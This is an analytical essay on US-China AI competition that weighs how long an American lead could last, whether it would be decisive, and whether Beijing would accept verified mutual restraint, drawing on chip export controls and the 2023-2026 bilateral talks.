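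Distillation needs far fewer chips than building a comparable model from scratch, because it trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic claims that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents the practice as part of a wider Chinese effort to get round export controls, alongside smuggling and renting chips. Several of China's leading AI companies deny relying on distillation.

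Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and that a repeated cycle of copying and release explains such a steady lag better than independent innovation does. But a steady ratio of American to Chinese compute would also produce a steady lag. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the papers Chinese companies publish. The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes about half the gap is compatible with both arguments. By that estimate, blocking distillation entirely might add about six months to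 the American lead, roughly doubling it.

Stealing model weights, a finished model's parameters, could erase a lead overnight, but the thief would still need compute to run many copies of the model and to build its successor. Largely for that reason, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China tries to steal American weights and research secrets yet stays three to six months behind through 2028. A 24-month lead would be much more vulnerable to theft, because the thief would gain two years of work at once.

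American and Chinese companies can read each other's papers, but published research favours whoever is behind. The first company to reach a new level of ability often uses extra compute because of its mistakes. A reader's comment on *Catch-up algorithmic progress* cites Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. The next models to reach the same level needed much less.

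### Will AI-assisted research widen the lead?

Anthropic expects AI to help widen the lead. More compute lets a company run more experiments and find better methods, and as AI models do more of the research, the company with the best models should pull further ahead.

AI that speeds up research may widen the gap in ability without lengthening the lead. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China on the same path, and at some point on it models become good enough to double the speed of research. The United States gets there first and works at double speed for a year before China arrives, doing what would once have taken two years. China's speed then doubles too, so it needs only 12 months to do the same work. The gap in ability has doubled, but the lead is still a year.

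The American lead will grow only if the United States gains more from automated research than China does when it reaches the same stage. That might happen, because automated researchers run on chips and the United States has many more of them. But Anthropic reports that Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own research. The more useful those models become for AI research, the more a developer helps its competitors by selling access to them.

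### Spending the lead

The coalition uses up its lead when it works more slowly than China. Suppose the United States starts *L* months ahead and then works at a fraction *s* of China's pace. After *t* months its lead is *L* − (1 − *s*)*t*. If it starts 12 months ahead and stops completely for six months of safety work, it has a six-month lead left to bargain with. If it instead works at half China's pace, a 12-month lead lasts two years, and a seven-month lead, about the average Epoch has measured, lasts 14 months.

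Even if the United States starts with a 24-month lead, a two-year negotiation gives China time to reach the level the United States was at when the talks began, unless the lead is growing. Any threat or promise that depended on China lacking those abilities will then have expired. If American developers stop work during the talks, China will draw level just as the talks end. If the developers continue at full speed, they will still be 24 months ahead, but they will have had no extra time for safety.

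The coalition can do safety work and hold talks at the same time, so it does not need to set aside separate time for each. But every month it slows down leaves it with less to bargain with, and Beijing would know that. While the coalition was paused, China could improve its position by negotiating slowly.

A pause for safety would also shorten America's military advantage, which lasts only until China has comparable systems. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, deters aggression and provides leverage over Beijing. That is plausible while the lead is growing, as it is in the scenario, but the deterrent and the leverage would shrink if democracies used the breathing room to slow down.

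### When is a lead decisive?

A lead is decisive if it leaves Beijing no hope of winning by competing further. In June 2026 Amodei said that a country with powerful AI facing one without it, or even one three years behind, would be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Three years is one and a half to three times the lead that Anthropic is aiming for, and about five times the present one. So even if Amodei is right about three years, his comparison doesn't show that a 12-month lead would be decisive.

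He is describing a time when AI has become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". With 100 million such geniuses, he would put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on weapons research. If AI were speeding up research that much, a 12-month lead might give as much advantage as a three-year lead did before. Nobody has measured how much military power each month of lead provides, and the amount probably differs from one kind of power to another.

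The American lead is likely to be most useful in hacking, because the weapon is software. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. It reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. UK AISI also treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best models before attackers have anything as good. But the advantage is brief. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Only a few American models had done this before.

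Drones, ships and power stations take much longer to build, however good the designs are, and China has the larger industrial base. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's protected home market and vast production capacity give it a scale that the United States can't match alone, though a coalition could. The Next Web says that China invests far more than America in energy and manufacturing, but that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, against China's $12.4 billion.

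*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that Chinese factories using AI produce data for improving it, and that open models reduce the compute they need to do so. This part of China's progress therefore depends less and less on the most advanced chips, and controls on training compute may not stop it. Anthropic concedes some of this, writing that China could overcome a deficit in intelligence if it put nearly-as-good models to use faster than the democracies did.

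The best reply to this objection is that compute also matters after training. If two countries had equally good models but one had 16 times the computing power, that country could run about 16 times as many copies, and some of those could design better factories. The other country would offset part of that advantage if its models needed less computing to run. UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, though prices are only a rough guide to the computing involved.

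A one-year lead would probably give the coalition a serious advantage in hacking and intelligence work, and a much smaller one in anything that has to be manufactured. China would still have its nuclear weapons. The lead would therefore fall somewhat short of decisive, unless AI research speeds up enough to make a year matter far more than it does now.

The entente strategy also depends on Beijing seeing that it is losing. The tests that show the widest gap are often government tests with unpublished questions, and companies may keep their strongest models private. Chinese leaders can more easily see public rankings in which their own models come close to the top. Washington could therefore conclude that its lead was decisive while Beijing, looking at different evidence, still thought it could win.

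## Would China have accepted restraint?

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether China would have accepted restraint, and the leadership itself may have no settled view. As far as the public record shows, Washington has never made Beijing a concrete, verifiable offer of restraint, so Beijing has never had to accept or refuse one. People who are confident either way infer China's intentions from what it has said, built and bought. Most of that evidence is weaker than it looks, because China would have done many of the same things whether it was willing to accept restraint or determined to refuse it.

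Evidence about whether China would have accepted restraint helps only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose someone thinks China is equally likely to be willing to accept restraint or determined to refuse it, then learns of a policy that a determined China would be twice as likely to adopt. The probability that China is willing falls from 50% to 33%. If China would have adopted the policy either way, the probability stays at 50%, however alarming the policy is.

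Weak evidence can add up, but only if the items are independent. Ten unrelated policies, each 1.1 times as likely from a determined China, would together bring the probability down to 28%. If all ten follow from a single decision to depend less on foreign suppliers, they count for little more than one policy, and the probability stays at about 48%.

### The case for a determined China

The fullest case is Tarun Chhabra's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Chhabra heads national security at Anthropic and previously worked in the Biden White House. Transformer, citing WIRED, counts him among the people behind the 2022 chip controls.

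He told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party does not want coexistence with the United States and seeks "run-the-table dominance" in the most important technologies. His main evidence is China's "dual circulation" policy, which he describes as making China independent of foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. He thinks Beijing wants a trade bargain in which America supplies its most advanced technology and Chinese officials hand out licences for rare earths and magnets. He says even that bargain would last only until China could make everything itself.

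If he is right about how the bargain would end, China might treat an AI agreement the same way and drop it after catching up. This is the most serious part of his case because it concerns whether China keeps its deals, while the rest concerns its ambition. But he is reasoning from trade, where any country that relies on a rival for essential parts has a reason to end that reliance. A mutual limit on AI would also bind the United States, so China could want to end its dependence on American chips and still see an advantage in keeping American AI limited.

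Chhabra also quotes Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, in April 2025. Xi conceded that China was short of "basic theory and key core technologies" and told officials to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative". Chhabra takes this as a rare admission of weakness from a leader mobilising his country to overtake America. In the official Chinese account of the same session, Xi also called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI safe and controllable, so his remarks, quoted selectively, could support either the view that China is set on winning or the view that it takes AI's risks seriously.

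China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is better evidence in one respect, because it can't have been a reaction to American controls on chipmaking equipment. The State Council adopted it in 2017, before the first of those controls. But the same plan includes provisions for keeping AI safe and controllable, so it is weak evidence that China would have refused restraint.

China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, in May 2024. Even a China willing to accept restraint would probably have done the same. According to Chhabra, the country imported over $400 billion worth of semiconductors in 2024, more than any other good, including oil. Most governments with that import bill would want a domestic industry, and the United States passed its own chip subsidies, worth about $52 billion, in 2022.

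The Chinese military's plans are somewhat stronger evidence. Chinese strategists treat "intelligentization", which means building AI into weapons, planning and command, as the next stage of modern warfare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Chhabra adds that China channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work under a doctrine called military-civil fusion.

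The Pentagon is doing similar things. Its request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, and Chhabra wants the armed forces to have the best capabilities of every leading American developer. Neither military is likely to hold back without an agreement, so China's programme mainly shows that China competes when nothing limits either side. But the programme also creates a powerful institution with a reason to oppose limits, which makes a determined China somewhat more likely.

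Many of these items are also closely related. Dual circulation, the chip fund and Xi's remarks about core technologies all reflect China's wish to stop relying on foreigners. Anyone who counts them as three separate pieces of evidence will be much too confident that China is hostile.

### Signs that China has other aims

The AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI through existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

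The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money for it than their American competitors. Transformer reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion in all, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Much of this comes from research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's author on how American companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017, for instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", which could come true if enough people act on it.

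This research gives good reasons to distrust some of the people who say China is racing. It is weaker evidence about whether China is racing, because a claim can be useful to the person who makes it and still be true, and because a government that was secretly racing would leave AGI out of its published plans.

China's emphasis on adoption may also result from a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scaling when they have less capital and fewer advanced chips. Chhabra also sees a shortage, but he thinks Beijing is "playing the cards it has" while it tries to close the gap in the most advanced models. If both are right about the shortage, China would be pushing adoption now whether it was willing to accept restraint or determined to catch up, and its preference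 would become clear only if it had plenty of chips.

The Chinese government's actions on chips are more informative than its plans. A state-led attempt to build AGI would need to pool a large share of the country's compute, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200, although Washington now permits the sales. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the chip as China tries to build its own supply (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He thinks the Chinese effort is probably many years behind.

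By turning down better chips, China gives up compute today. A government that expected the race to be settled in the next two or three years would probably take every chip it could get, so the refusal is real evidence that China is not trying to win quickly. It is little evidence against a longer effort, because a country planning to compete for decades might accept a slower start in return for a supply that no rival can cut off. The smuggling and overseas rentals also suggest that Chinese companies are keener on American chips than their government is.

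None of this means China would accept the deal that the entente strategy plans to offer. Beijing could have no interest in racing to AGI and still refuse an agreement, particularly one that let foreigners inspect its data centres. If Chinese planners think of AI as something like electricity, they may see no more reason to limit it than to limit electricity. Beijing's answer would then depend on how intrusive the checks were and how much danger it saw in going without them. The evidence about adoption therefore lowers the probability of a Chinese sprint by more than it raises the probability of a deal.

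### What Beijing says about limits

In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A few days earlier, the White House had released its own AI Action Plan, which begins with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI.

The Chinese document seems much more cooperative than the other. It supports international work on testing and risk assessment, shared infrastructure for poorer countries and a larger role for the United Nations. But it doesn't propose limits on what AI systems may do or any inspection of the companies that build them, so China would have given up very little by accepting it.

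A determined China would have good reasons to publish such a plan, which appeals to countries that an American-led coalition might leave out and makes Washington look like the obstacle. A year later, at the same conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Chinese officials still want the UN to have a central role. A willing China would prefer the UN too, since China has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly.

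China already restrains its own AI developers to some extent. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Many of the requirements concern political content, so the Party may simply be protecting itself from what chatbots tell citizens. Even so, the rules show that Beijing is able, and sometimes willing, to make its developers wait for permission. A government that cared only about winning the AI race would probably not have made them wait. Official guidance from September 2024 also lists loss of human control over AI as a risk, though the guidance isn't binding.

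Some of China's best-known scientists have gone much further than their government. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, joined the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and others in Beijing in March 2024 to propose "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is close to the kind of limit a restraint agreement would contain.

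But they can't commit the Party, and the authorities might tolerate such statements for the sake of appearances. A private remark is better evidence that there is a real argument inside China. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai had complained that the opening line of the American plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. The participant evidently thought that someone in Beijing could be persuaded.

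### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. Chhabra, then at the White House, co-led the American delegation. US officials said beforehand that their technology controls were not negotiable. At the talks, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions.

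The most specific agreement of the period followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and six months earlier an American arms-control official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. So on this one point, China agreed to a limit after the United States had accepted it first and asked China to do the same.

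That is weak evidence that China was willing to accept restraint. China gave up almost nothing by making the promise, since no nuclear power was known to want a machine to make that decision. The two leaders also announced no way of checking compliance, so a China that planned to cheat could have made the promise as easily as one that meant to keep it.

Official talks then lapsed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI. A foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries needed to work together to promote and govern the technology, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the September session as the first under Trump. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue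 on AI* (2026) reports that it took place within a round of trade negotiations. The same negotiators were also working on tariffs.

Before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". Xi sounded different in public, saying that both countries have a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). He also called for the two sides to work together to prevent its misuse and to stop "erecting mutual barriers", according to the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026). The barriers can only have been restrictions such as the chip controls, so his most concrete request was for fewer limits on China.

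The summit produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the text each government published.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
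| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses his own replacement, which he said Xi seemed to like. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". This is a reason to be cautious about Trump's other reports of what China thinks, including his claim that Beijing also wants to leave AI as it is.

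The two texts are nearly identical in substance, and neither limits anything. The announced AI terms do not include the ban on AI-assisted bioweapons that Amodei had hoped for. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent expected later talks to cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments would like to keep these dangers out of other people's hands, so even a determined China would be happy to discuss them.

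According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. A government that sees an offer to talk as a sign of weakness may wait for a better offer, even if it is willing in principle.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Six days later the Commerce Department issued new rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

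The main result for AI is known only from the American side. Bessent said on television the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should never take major military action by itself. On its face, this promise is much broader than the one made in Lima, because it covers conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons. In the same interview, Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

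Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI may mean little. VOA reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese version, taken from Xinhua. In it, Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

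Trump's own position is unclear. He said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese officials trying to work out what Washington would accept could find support for conflicting answers in these statements.

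Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by late November, so the summit may have been the exchange they promised. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce would probably be left for that meeting.

### No offer means no test

Across these three years, American officials raised complaints, principles and procedures with Beijing, but none of the published results includes a proposal that both countries stop short of some capability, or slow down by some amount, and let the other side check. Washington may have proposed this in private, though it would have had little reason to hide a Chinese refusal. On the public record, China has neither refused restraint nor accepted it. It has complained about chip controls, but nobody offered to trade them for anything,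 and Xi's remarks about human control don't amount to an acceptance.

Beijing hasn't made an offer either, and people who think China is willing usually give this too little attention. China is behind, so a ceiling on capabilities would work in its favour. A Chinese government that feared uncontrolled AI and was ready to accept inspection would have had good reason to propose a ceiling and make Washington explain its refusal.

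Beijing may have innocent reasons for its silence. Chinese leaders may have assumed that Washington would say no, or worried that an offer would reveal their weakness. They may also dislike inspection more than they fear AI, or have thought too little about AGI to have a position. The last two would make an agreement harder to reach, even though neither involves a determination to race. On balance, the silence makes it a little less likely that China would have accepted restraint.

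The evidence supports only a loose estimate. There is real evidence against the view that China is racing all-out, slight evidence that it is interested in limits, and almost none about whether it would accept checks or keep its word. Someone could reasonably put the probability that China is willing to accept restraint at 25% or at 60%, but 5% or 95% would be hard to justify.

Given that uncertainty, the choice of strategy depends mostly on which mistake would be worse. If wrongly trusting China were nine times as harmful as wrongly distrusting it, the coalition would need to be 90% confident that China was willing to accept restraint, and nothing in the record comes close to supporting that. If wrongly distrusting China were nine times as harmful instead, 10% confidence would be enough, and the coalition should treat China as willing. Amodei and Tegmark can therefore accept the same evidence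 and each keep his own policy.

### What would tell the two Chinas apart

The most useful evidence would be Beijing's answer to a specific offer of mutual limits with checks strong enough to catch cheating. A determined China might sign an agreement with weak checks and ignore it. Invented figures can illustrate how much the strength of the checks matters, starting from an even chance that China is willing.

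| Offer | A willing China accepts | A determined China accepts | Probability of a willing China after acceptance | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Strong checks | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

A Chinese signature would be very good evidence that China was willing to accept restraint if the deal had strong checks, but it would hardly change the estimate if the checks were weak. A refusal would be less conclusive in both cases, because a willing China might still reject a particular offer as lopsided or as cover for spying. If Beijing wanted a deal, it would probably come back with different terms, such as inspectors from a neutral country or a ceiling on AI development instead of a limit on its speed. If it rejected every form of checking while praising cooperation in general, the probability that it was willing would fall sharply.

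Some smaller tests are possible without a treaty. The incident channel is one, if China uses it to report an accident that embarrasses a Chinese company and that the Americans would not otherwise have found out about. Routine messages about criminals misusing AI would prove very little. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could also be informative, since a country has reason to withhold results that expose the weaknesses of its best models.

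China's conduct at home would also help show whether it would accept restraint. If regulators held back a leading Chinese model because it was dangerous, and not because of its political content, they would be giving up ground to rivals for the sake of safety. A sudden effort to gather the country's chips into a few state-run data centres would suggest that China would not accept restraint, especially if Beijing also reversed itself and bought every H200 it could. American intelligence agencies could probably detect a project of that size before it was finished, but they would have more trouble telling whether China had started it to win or in response to being shut out.

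## What happens if China was ready to cooperate earlier?

If China was willing to accept verified limits on AI and Washington wrongly assumed it would refuse, building a lead could weaken the officials in Beijing who argued for restraint. Chip controls and a declared aim of military superiority would look hostile, which would make those officials seem naive and shift money and authority to the officials who want self-sufficiency and a national AI programme. By the time the coalition made its offer, the people who would have accepted it might no longer set policy.

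In this way, mistaken distrust could make China determined to compete when it had been willing to cooperate. The evidence that something like this happened is strong for chip policy and much weaker for AI policy.

### Why a willing government might race

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) adds that governments often don't notice they are in one. A government that thinks its own weapons are obviously defensive will take any objection to them as a sign of aggression. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told a senator that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". American officials who consider chip controls purely defensive could easily interpret China's complaints the same way. AI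 may make the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

Jervis explains the dilemma with a game called the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave to chase a rabbit. A China willing to cooperate would rank the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: both countries hold back, China races alone, both race, and China holds back while the United States races. Suppose these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to China, and *q* is the probability Beijing assigns to the Americans holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) to China and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so China should hold back if *q* is above 50%.

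Suppose the coalition announces that it will use its lead to gain military superiority. Being left behind then looks much worse to Beijing, with a payoff of, say, −5 instead of 1. China still likes mutual restraint best, but it should now hold back only if *q*, the chance that the Americans won't race, is above 87.5%. The announcement probably lowers *q* as well.

Governments can also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, and favoured building, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. In Amodei's 2024 version of the strategy, the coalition likewise never considers accepting limits on itself.

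### Chip policy before and after October 2022

The export controls of October 2022 are the obvious place to look for a Chinese reaction. Earlier American controls had let China advance, but more slowly than the United States and its allies. According to *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the new rules fixed the permitted level of technology, so that China would fall further behind as the rest of the world improved. They also covered the whole country, not just its military users. A Chinese leader could reasonably think that the United States wanted to hold China back.

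Beijing said as much when a foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted by China-US Focus, accused Washington of using the controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies". In December 2022 China filed a case at the World Trade Organization. But CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* found almost no response in the first days beyond a complaint about "technological bullying". Xi did refer several times to self-reliance in science and technology in his report to the Party congress that October.

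CSIS argues that this reaction was mild because China had already begun responding in April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, from American chips. ZTE had sold equipment containing American chips to Iran in breach of US sanctions, pleaded guilty, and then broken the terms of its settlement. Within months of the cutoff it was close to bankruptcy, and it survived only because Trump intervened at Xi's personal request.

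That July, the newspaper of China's science ministry began publishing a list of 35 technologies that foreign countries could cut off. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and chipmaking equipment with government help. The state chip fund had started with about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and received about 204 billion more in 2019. Officials now used subsidies to replace foreign suppliers rather than to pursue the most profitable markets. An American official told CSIS that, on a scale of one to ten, China's push for self-sufficiency was "already an eleven" before October 2022.

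This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' account. The 2022 controls can't have caused an effort that was already at full strength. The ZTE case can't have started it either, because the chip fund was four years older, and in 2015 the government was already planning, under its main industrial policy, Made in China 2025, to replace most imports in key industries within ten years.

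But CSIS also finds that the ZTE case made self-sufficiency in chips an urgent matter of national security for China, where it had been one economic goal among many. So American pressure did harden Chinese policy, but starting in 2018, not in 2022 as some people assume. The case also shows that even a justified measure can convince a rival that it is in danger, since ZTE had admitted breaking the law.

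The ZTE case also weakens some of the evidence that China was determined all along. Chhabra's main evidence was Beijing's policy of making other countries depend on Chinese suppliers while reducing its own dependence on theirs. In April 2020, two years after the ZTE case, Xi called for tightening foreign dependence on China and said the purpose was to deter others from cutting off China's supplies. This could have been an old ambition or a reaction to the ZTE case.

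The 2022 controls still made a difference. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that their "principal effect" was to speed up the use of Chinese equipment and products. More money probably contributed, since the state fund's 2024 round was about two-thirds larger than its 2019 round. But money alone had not been enough before. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *China determined not to be slowed by U.S. chip controls*, China missed its chip goals for 2020 and was only about 20% self-sufficient at the end of 2022.

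Chinese suppliers had also lacked customers, because a Chinese chipmaker has little reason to buy an inferior Chinese machine while it can get a better foreign one. The controls removed that choice for the most advanced equipment. Beijing has since restricted it further by requiring companies building chip plants in China to show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. These suppliers would have a strong interest in opposing any deal that let the foreign machines back in.

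### What China did when Washington relented

Since mid-2025 Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China some of the chips it once withheld. This is the closest thing so far to a small trial of offering China a deal later, and Beijing has turned down most of the chips.

| Nvidia chip | American position | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Allowed sales to resume in July 2025 | Questioned Nvidia about security risks and discouraged purchases |
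| RTX Pro 6000D | Did not restrict it, because Nvidia had designed it to stay within the limits | Told companies in September 2025 to stop testing it and cancel their orders |
| H200 | Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales | Halted orders in January 2026, then let in small quantities |

The H20 case suggests that hostile language can matter even when the policy is generous. In a television interview, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". According to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and three regulators stepped up their efforts to steer companies towards Chinese chips.

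Lutnick's remark probably did not change the policy by itself. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that China had been moving away from foreign chips for years. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) also reports that regulators summoned Nvidia over security fears that someone could track the H20 and switch it off remotely. But the remark gave officials who wanted self-sufficiency a useful argument, because an American cabinet member had just said that dependence was the aim.

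China's fear of tracking could also make a future agreement harder to verify. One way to check a limit on compute would be to have advanced chips report their location, and Beijing already suspects that American chips do this.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 has varied with its needs. In January 2026 officials told some companies that they could buy the chip only in special circumstances, such as for university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). By July the government was preparing to let selected companies buy limited numbers. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts described this as a temporary way to relieve a shortage of computing power for training models while Chinese chipmakers caught up. But in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, and several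 large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

Chinese companies seem much less hardened than their government. Several of their heads have said they want to build AGI, but those statements don't show whether the controls made them want it more. Their chip orders are better evidence of what they want. CNA cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. These companies would presumably welcome a deal that restored their access to the best chips.

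Beijing's reluctance is a problem for the entente strategy because chips are a large part of the reward that Amodei's June 2026 version offers China. The longer the coalition withholds them, the more China invests in replacements and the less the reward is worth. The coalition would then have to rely more on threats.

The comparison with the later offer is imperfect, though, because Washington held back its best chips, could withdraw permission for the others at any time, and offered no limits on American AI in return. Beijing might respond differently to full access combined with mutual restraint. A determined China planning for a long contest would also have turned down many of these chips, so the refusals don't prove that American pressure changed anyone's mind.

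### Has AI policy hardened as well?

China shows little sign of racing to AGI two years after Tegmark predicted that the entente strategy would make it do so. Rendall and colleagues, who share many of his worries, wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". By then, the most important chip controls were four years old, and Trump had repeatedly said that the United States must win.

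Critics should admit that the last step they describe, from self-sufficiency to a national AGI project, has not visibly happened. American pressure may have less effect on Chinese AI policy than Tegmark thinks. The controls may have hardened China's intentions while denying it enough chips to act on them. Or Chinese leaders may not yet believe that AGI is close, in which case they could change course quickly once they do. Nobody outside the leadership can rule out any of these explanations.

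It is also hard to tell whether Chinese advocates of restraint have lost influence. The main evidence that they have is the remark made in Shanghai in 2025 that America's declared aim of dominance had made their work very hard. Still, Xi was publicly calling for human control of AI in late 2026, so the subject has not become taboo in China. Calls for cooperation have also drawn criticism in the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists on a panel to call for more cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer.

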